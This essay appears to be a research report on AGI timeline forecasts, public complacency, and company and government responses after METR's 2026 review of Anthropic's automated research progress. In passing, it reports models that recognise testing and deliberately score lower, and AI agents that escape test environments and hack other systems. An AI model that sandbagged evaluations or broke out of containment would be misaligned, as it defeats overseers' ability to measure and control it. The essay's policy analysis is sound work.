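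METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Sceptics had other objections. Mowshowitz, who was already convinced of the acceleration, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one big jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. The evidence for a lasting change comes largely from unreleased models. The lower estimate of 1.4 times is a related problem. Anthropic may have scored its older models too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's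 models look weaker.

Some doubted that benchmarks reflect real work at all. A reader who uses AI every day told Patel that he saw nothing like this in his own job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that today's models are poor at learning on the job and can't automate all white-collar work. This answers the reader fairly well, because AI could become very good at AI research, where a computer can score many results, while still struggling in an ordinary office. But Patel's forecast then depends on AI getting from research to office work, and METR's report contains little evidence about that step. Patel himself asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

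### Good updating or overreaction

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction, but should have moved months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress, and six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had published an estimate that its research had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. Anyone who took that seriously should have expected METR to find something similar. If so, the November revisions were predictable, which a rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be. He also worries that some people then went too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His own estimate for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

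Both complaints can be right. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. METR's team saw strong evidence, while the public saw a noisy estimate from one company's benchmarks. If the same pattern applied, METR's staff would tend to revise their views too little and its readers would tend to revise theirs too much.

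The 4% figure allows a rough check on the size of the revision. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI's contribution really was 1.7 times or more, and 10% of the time if it was smaller. A forecaster who starts at 4% should then end at 20%:

(4 ÷ 96) × (60 ÷ 10) = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 4

To move from 4% to 80%, the forecaster would need a report that was 96 times as likely in one case as in the other. A public estimate that METR thinks could be as low as 1.3 can't be evidence that strong. So people who really believed the 4% have overreacted if they now treat the 1.7 as established.

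Lifland and colleagues took the better option of concluding that the 4% had been wrong in the first place, and published a list of possible faults in their model. A probability from a model is only as good as the model, and a sensible person would have given such a surprise much more than a 4% chance all along. That supports the revision, but it also means the earlier forecast of AI's pace gave too narrow a range.

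Their ranges for the arrival date held up better. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's August dates for the coder probably implied no more than about a 15% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2028. Three months later, he thought one was more likely than not by then. A rational forecaster's estimate has at most a 30% chance (15 ÷ 50) of ever rising from 15% to 50%, since otherwise the starting figure should have been higher, so this shift isn't alarming. By the same rule, the chance of rising from 4% to 80% is at most 5%. Lifland had widened his range of dates to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and in this case he was right to do so.

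On balance, the direction of the November revisions looks well justified, and a substantial chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 seems hard to deny. The evidence outsiders can check doesn't clearly support a chance above 50%. Forecasters who go above 50% are relying partly on METR's judgment of evidence they haven't seen themselves, and partly on trends that are only about a year old.

A better test will come soon. In his debate with Erdil, which Patel hosted in late November, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI has reached only Erdil's level by the end of 2027 and human researchers still run the laboratories, Kokotajlo will have to move his dates later for the second time in three years.

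## Whether admitting uncertainty makes people complacent

Forecasters who may have to change their dates again have good reason to give a range instead of a single year. But a minister who learns that AGI could arrive next year or after 2050 may use that as an excuse to do nothing. Complacency means preparing less than one's own stated probabilities and stakes would justify. A government that gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving this decade and does little may be wrong but isn't complacent, while one that does equally little despite giving it a 30% chance probably is.

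A wide range could lead to complacency in four ways:

- Listeners plan for whichever date suits them, like the mayor in Ord's volcano comparison.
- They wait for a clear signal that AGI is near.
- They see that other people seem calm and conclude that nothing is wrong.
- They stop trusting a speaker who can't give them a date.

Hiding the range of possible dates is risky too. In early 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by 2028. If he had simply announced AGI by 2028, he would, by his own estimate, have had a nearly three in four chance of being wrong, and people might then have ignored his next warning. The dispute over the title of *AI 2027* was partly about this risk.

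### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and some sat with two other students who knew as little as they did.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
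| One student alone | 75% |
| One student and two calm actors | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each of the three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Most groups stayed where they were, even when the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, sees only calm faces, and takes them as a sign that nothing is wrong.

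In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment to argue that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. He pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was close, but thought people would be able to dispute every one. No sign would then make it socially safe to act, so waiting for one before starting to prepare would not be a workable plan.

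Yudkowsky gave examples of experts who failed to foresee imminent breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also recalled a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. When he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years, there was a silence before two of them gave hesitant answers. He concluded that people who called AGI distant mostly weren't using any model of future progress.

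Wright and Fermi are weak evidence, because Yudkowsky chose them for having been wrong. A surprised forecaster may not have made a mistake, since if an event has the same chance of happening every year, the expected wait stays the same until it happens. But this also supports Yudkowsky's practical advice, because a person who waits for such an event to look closer won't start preparing before it happens.

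One reader objected that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drilled them to. Governments could likewise decide in advance how to respond when AI reaches a certain milestone, and rehearse that response, even if the milestone is somewhat arbitrary. The RAND researchers' triggers for reviewing plans could work this way.

The experiment may also support a different lesson from Yudkowsky's. He thought a fear of looking foolish kept people from acting, and that they mistook this fear for doubt about the fire. But the students who had not reported the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They could have been making excuses. If they were telling the truth, the calm around them had changed what they believed, and clearer evidence might have persuaded them that there was a fire.

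It is also doubtful that AI researchers are hiding their views from each other in this way. If they were, many would wrongly think they expected AGI much sooner than their colleagues did, but few of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical view. The question was about dates rather than fear, so the answers don't rule out hidden worry.

People who do nothing about AI in late 2026 can also hardly blame the silence of those around them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown.

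### Signals that came and were replaced

Some people did name their signals in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), a computer scientist recalls how he and his colleagues talked about AI taking over the world twenty years ago. Even the most sceptical of them would have agreed that there would be warnings first, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems.

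By September 2026 Aaronson thought these warnings had arrived. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each feat by saying nobody doubted AI could do it, then name a new feat that would really change their minds. He describes himself as a sceptic from 2006 who has honestly taken account of the news. As a test, he imagines sending the past few weeks' headlines back twenty years and asks whether he would have agreed that they looked like the beginning of an AI takeoff.

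This is one man's memory of his colleagues' views, and he quotes none of them. People can also have good reasons to replace a signal, because AI sometimes achieves a feat by a narrow method nobody had thought of, and the feat turns out to need less general ability than people had assumed. Yudkowsky accepted this, which is partly why he thought every signal would be arguable. The test would be much stronger if people wrote down beforehand which result would change which decision.

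Aaronson is also a counterexample to the strictest version of the "no fire alarm" argument, because the signals changed his mind. METR's report similarly led several forecasters to revise their predictions within days.

His story doesn't show that admitting uncertainty makes people wait. The colleagues he describes thought the danger was wildly implausible, and Yudkowsky's panellists agreed that AGI was very far off. Both groups were complacent because they were confident that AGI would arrive late. A forecast with a wide range of dates, including some probability on the next decade, would have given them more reason to prepare.

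### Trust in someone who gives a range

Experts often worry that the public will distrust them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total.

In the first experiment, participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave a single figure of 1,484,000. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third replaced the range with a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Participants then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who had produced it.

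The table gives the combined effects from all four experiments, relative to a figure given with no stated uncertainty. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings normally vary.

| Rating | Effect of adding a range | Effect of a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

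Among 100 people who saw the number with no stated uncertainty, ranked from least to most trusting of it, an average reader who saw the range would place about 44th, and an average reader who saw the vague statement about 29th. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and hardly reduced trust in the source.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw a range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and the statisticians didn't measurably fall. In a later pair of studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, vague statements again reduced trust in the information more than ranges did, but the effect on trust in the source was inconsistent.

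Some people react badly to admitted uncertainty, even when the average reaction doesn't show it. According to a review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, giving a range made the speaker seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants in several studies of environmental risks, and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, women with less education found a statistical range confusing and trusted the information less, while women with more education were more accepting. A minister who presents an AGI forecast as a range to the whole country can expect some listeners to trust it less.

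Unlike AGI forecasts, these studies concern present facts. People may expect more uncertainty about the future and forgive it more easily, but nobody can check an AGI forecast against a census or payroll records. AGI forecasts also have extremely wide ranges. One of the experiments did test a wide range, using an article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust held up when the article gave both the estimate and the range, but fell by about a third of a standard deviation when it gave only the range.

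This suggests that a forecaster should give a median and a range rather than saying only that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. But the participants rated their trust and had nothing to prepare for, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would have acted on the number.

Experts' calm tone may make people more complacent than the wide range of their estimates does. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, discusses a November post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, problems with AI's goals would stop people from living normally, for instance because they were dead or enslaved. Most people who believed this would be frantic, but the warning was "buried within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Readers may reasonably wonder whether someone so composed really believes it.

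Wennerberg's evidence is mostly personal, such as a book talk audience that laughed when he asked about the subject. His own comparison with protesters who chain themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters also shows the limits of emotion, because nobody doubts their sincerity but most people haven't joined them.

An experiment gives some support to speaking more openly. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players had to invest enough as a group to avoid a loss for everyone. Groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Free riders didn't change, but cooperative players were more willing to keep investing as failure came closer. A forecaster can also say that she is frightened and still give a range, although a minister has less reason to listen to her than players who share a loss have to listen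 to each other.

### Whether an earlier date makes people act

If people become complacent by choosing the late end of a range, a late date should leave them less concerned than an early one. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly divided 2,440 US adults into a control group and three groups that each read about job losses from "transformative AI" on a different timeline (2026, 2030 or 2060).

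In general, the people who read earlier dates weren't more concerned about losing jobs to AI. They also weren't more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the dates raised concern compared with the control group, but it didn't change which policies people wanted.

A 34-year difference in the date might have had a small effect that the experiment missed, but probably not a large one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size would usually reveal a gap of eight percentage points in support for a policy, but could easily miss a gap of three.

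A listener who picks the convenient end of a range believes something like the 2060 text. People who read that text were about as concerned as those who read the 2026 text, so this habit probably makes little difference to public opinion. It could matter more for ministers and company boards, because they decide when to spend money, and a ten-year project makes sense if AGI is expected in 2060 but not if it is expected in 2026. Menon and Zhang asked about lost jobs, which people may find easier to imagine than a catastrophe, and gave each group one date rather than a range.

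*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found similarly disappointing results on climate change. It tested letters from an imagined future person or child, which should make a distant danger feel close and personal. Compared with a plain factual message, the letters produced no statistically significant increase in support for climate policies or in donations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate statements about AI before and after a short reading, and their answers didn't change significantly either.

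Short texts may be too weak to change people's minds about a subject they have already heard a lot about. They also don't reproduce a real campaign, where people hear a message many times and discuss it with friends. But the results are evidence against the common hopes that a frightening early date will make the public demand action and that hiding the later dates will keep people alert.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

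People can also fail to prepare for a danger they fully understand. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this in an experiment. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes and extends their experiment.

Barrett and Dannenberg put players in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The versions of the game differed only in how precisely the players knew the threshold, and ten groups played each version.

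A simple calculation shows why this matters. An extra expensive chip is worth €0.05 to the player who buys it, plus €15 times the chance that this chip is the one that saves the group. If the threshold could equally well be anywhere within a range of *w* chips, that chance is about 1/*w*, so the chip is worth:

15/*w* + 0.05

The chip costs €1, so it pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

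| Threshold | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 80% |
| 145–155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | About €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | About €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | About €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed where the calculation predicts. Even in the last row, one more chip was worth about €2 to the ten players together, twice its cost. But the player who bought it paid the whole cost and got a tenth of the benefit.

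Barrett and Dannenberg had found earlier that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect, which the same reasoning explains. If a group needs one more chip to reach a known threshold, that chip is well worth €1 whether the loss it prevents turns out to be €10 or €20.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through could keep a group from missing the threshold. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each player $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared account. If the account ended below the threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money.

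| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, narrowed to $84–156 in round 6 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, narrowed to $108–132 in round 6 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the vague one had no reliable effect. The difference between 70% and 30% could still be due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, the total that made a group completely safe, which came to $22 per person.

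These games are an imperfect model of AGI, because the players knew exactly when the game would end but not how much they had to pay. For AGI, both the date and the necessary amount of preparation are unknown. The games most closely match competing companies that each decide how far to push their models when nobody knows where the danger begins. Each company keeps the profit from going one step further, and that step probably won't be the one that causes a disaster. METR's November estimate has wide margins, so it resembles the vague warning more than the precise one.

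The players who held back knew the odds and responded to them sensibly, so they weren't complacent in the ordinary sense. Concealing the uncertainty would have changed their behaviour only if they had believed a false exact figure. Rules that make everyone contribute would address the problem more directly. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so telling people about a danger of unknown size or distance is still better than not mentioning it.

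### When a warning date passes

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them a natural place to look for the "cry wolf" effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

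A later study found no such effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The true share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter, and people's guesses about that share were unrelated to the true figure. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, which matter more than self-reported behavior, but areas with many false alarms could also differ in ways their analysis missed. Together, the two results suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but don't make most people ignore the next warning.

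AGI warnings could lose their effect faster than tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while a pause in AI development could greatly reduce a country's economic growth, so people will tolerate fewer mistakes. Official tornado warnings also come from a single weather service, while dozens of people with different track records warn about AGI, and the public may blame all of them when one is wrong.

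In the 2023 survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), US adults guessed how many years away AGI was. Leaving out those who thought it would never come, the median answer was two years, a date that has now passed. But the same people put human-level AI five years away, so many of them probably didn't know what "AGI" meant, and few would have noticed that their guess had failed. Their level of concern after 2025 is therefore a weak test of whether missed dates make people complacent.

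Concern about AI doesn't seem to have fallen. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports a figure of 64% in September 2026 for AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC.

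The 15-point rise probably comes mostly from how the pollsters asked the question. In 2023, 19% of respondents said they were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll picked a side. Without the uncertain respondents, the 2023 figure is about 60%. AI also improved a lot between the two polls, which could have hidden some loss of trust in the people who give warnings.

A forecaster who publishes probabilities is better protected against being proved wrong, because a 27% chance of AGI by 2028 can still have been a sound estimate if 2028 passes without AGI. This works only if listeners remember the 27%, and they often remember the year instead, so it helps if the forecaster says in advance what they will conclude if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

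### Why worry is not preparation

American adults were worried about AI by autumn 2026, even though experts still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government.

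CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

People can think AI is moving too fast without expecting AGI soon. In Anthropic's survey, only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, a far smaller share than among Anthropic's staff. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of adults (64 − 39 = 25%) think AI is moving too fast but don't expect it to be capable of such a discovery by then. Many have more immediate concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job.

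So the public is concerned about AI, and in that sense isn't complacent. But preparation takes money, skill and time away from other things, while a person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving up anything or ranking AI above the cost of living. Hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The same gap appeared on a small scale in the Menon and Zhang experiment, where reading about AI and jobs raised concern but didn't change policy preferences.

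Many worried people also don't know what they could usefully do. Theusch brought up the *Terminator* films and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Aaronson, who knows far more about AI, writes that he no longer has any idea what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Both men are already alarmed, so a more frightening forecast would be of little use to them unless it came with something they could do.

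Voters who want action on AI need politicians who will take it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Fortune reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue, and that he has resisted a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. His reason is closer to the threshold games than to the smoke-filled room experiment, because it depends on what he believes a rival would do. A more certain date for AGI wouldn't remove that belief, and an early date could make the race look more urgent.

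Polls therefore can't show whether a country is complacent about AGI. Judging that requires comparing the probabilities its government accepts with the staff, money and rules it has committed. How calm or frightened a government is doesn't show how well it has prepared.

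## What governments, companies and investors have done while the date is unknown

Governments seldom mention a probability of AGI when they announce a policy, but both governments and companies nearly always give a reason for their decisions. Sometimes they say that nobody knows how soon AI will become dangerous. More often they cite a rival, an accident, a missing technical standard or something else. These statements are only moderate evidence of what drove a decision, because they can leave out the real reason.

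### The evidence dilemma

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change within months, while evidence about its effects takes much longer to collect. Governments that act early may lock in rules that are useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

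Governments can easily regulate too early or too late. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This made sense when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. But they can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, so a dangerous model might stay below the limit. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. A government that waits for clear evidence before it starts could be several generations of models behind by the time it finishes.

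The earlier calculation of option value had the same structure, since waiting was worthwhile only if useful evidence arrived in time. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say which mistake is worse. Their dilemma is also broader than the question of when AGI will arrive, because a government that knew it would arrive in 2035 would still have to guess which rules would work.

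In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel also warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but might get it only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the panel's warning adds little independent support to the report's.

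### Promises tied to abilities instead of dates

AI companies' usual answer to the dilemma is the if-then commitment, a promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. It generally works like this:

1. The company works out how a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses a threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes a real danger.
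3. It tests its models for that ability, often with an alarm set somewhat below the threshold.
4. If a model sets off the alarm, the company adds the safeguards it promised, or stops until it can.

Such a promise doesn't require anyone to know when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can support the same threshold, and the person with the later date expects to give up nothing for a long time.

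Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025. Bengio and colleagues compare the versions in place at the end of that year.

| Company | What sets off the response | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Add safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards meet a stricter standard |
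| Anthropic, level 3 | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Meet stricter standards for security, release or both |
| Meta, "High" | The model reaches the second-highest risk level | Don't release it |
| Meta, "Critical" | The model reaches the highest risk level | Stop development |

These promises have already changed what companies do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards before releasing new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

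Measuring a model's abilities is the weakest part of the scheme. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that in experiments some have scored lower than they could have. Even with perfect tests, a company can find a dangerous ability too late to prepare for it.

An invented example shows how. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 100, and that scores double every four months. The company tests every six months and then needs six more months to build its safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alarm level, and a full year passes before the safeguards are ready. Scores double three times in that year, so the company must set its alarm no higher than:

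100 ÷ 2³ = 12.5

If progress speeds up and scores double every two months, a model that scores just under the alarm threshold of 12.5 on one test will reach the danger level of 100 by the next test, six months later. The alarm will go off then, but the safeguards will take another six months. To allow enough time at this pace, the threshold would have to be about 1.6 (100 ÷ 2⁶), which would set off the alarm for models that are nowhere near dangerous.

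Instead of predicting when AGI will arrive, a company that uses these triggers has to predict how fast an ability will grow over the next year. That is much easier, though METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before shows that companies can still get this wrong.

### When companies reached their own thresholds

In August 2026 OpenAI came close to "Critical", its highest threshold for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that threshold. It also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident arose from a model evaluation, a test meant to find dangers before release.

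According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and began rewriting the document that contained the threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. A company that only wanted to escape its promise would have had little reason to take on that expense. Still, a promise is weaker if the company can revise it just as it starts to matter.

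Anthropic had gone further in February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

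OpenAI cited what its models could do as the reason for its change, and the Anthropic executive cited competitors. Neither cited uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Anthropic's list of versions shows four more revisions of its policy between April and July 2026. Outsiders can hardly hold a company to a policy that changes about once a month, though some revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast.

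In November, Anthropic said it had reached another threshold, this one for AI that doubles the pace at which AI's abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents the company published a day apart. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told the US financial regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

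The two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on expected models also gives a company time to prepare, which solves the problem in the invented example. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement. If-then commitments were supposed to replace disputed forecasts with tests, but the company has gone back to a forecast that only its own staff can properly check.

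Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain how effective these commitments are. The documents are mostly new, no standard external audit exists, and companies rarely state a risk as a number, whereas regulators of aircraft and nuclear power do. A study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the calls to slow down

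In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They called it "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", but saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development.

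The signatories cited uncertainty as a reason to act, although they were uncertain about the speed of progress rather than a date, and they gave no year for AGI. They wanted the option to buy time if progress became too fast, and wanted it in place before anyone knew whether they would need it.

Some signatories said their own predictions had been wrong. Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had worked on measuring AI's abilities for three years and was still shocked by the recent pace. Both had better information than almost anyone outside the companies, so their surprise is a good reason for everyone else to allow for large errors in their own forecasts.

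The request was also modest. It committed nobody to slow down, and the signatories included some of the people best placed to do so, among them Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the statement, they hadn't done so because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Anthropic executive gave the same reason for dropping the pledge to pause. John Schulman, another signatory, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate rather than wait for the government.

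By September company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown, but competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

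President Trump objects to a slowdown because he says China would gain from it. That objection doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. The best answer is an agreement that China also joins and that each side can check. The July signatories wanted the government to help develop the tools for such an agreement.

His administration has nonetheless responded to the danger. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a shift after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. By December the White House had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The government acted in response to a measured ability after years of forecasts had not persuaded it to. This is much how an if-then commitment is meant to work,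 except that nobody had planned the response in advance.

Company leaders' calls for restraint are easier to judge when they come with draft legislation. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

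In November, Amodei published his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He begins by arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good reason to act whatever the date, but it also makes the details of a law more important, and the October draft had been a poor start.

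### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

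| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast AI's abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

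The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the July signatories wanted. The regulator could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' abilities, or on the resources it uses to build them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on speed makes sense whether AGI is two years away or twenty, although in the second case it would probably rarely apply.

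The bill's sponsors argued for it without relying on a date for AGI. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said companies should show they had prepared properly before releasing powerful systems widely. Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a growing number of expert warnings.

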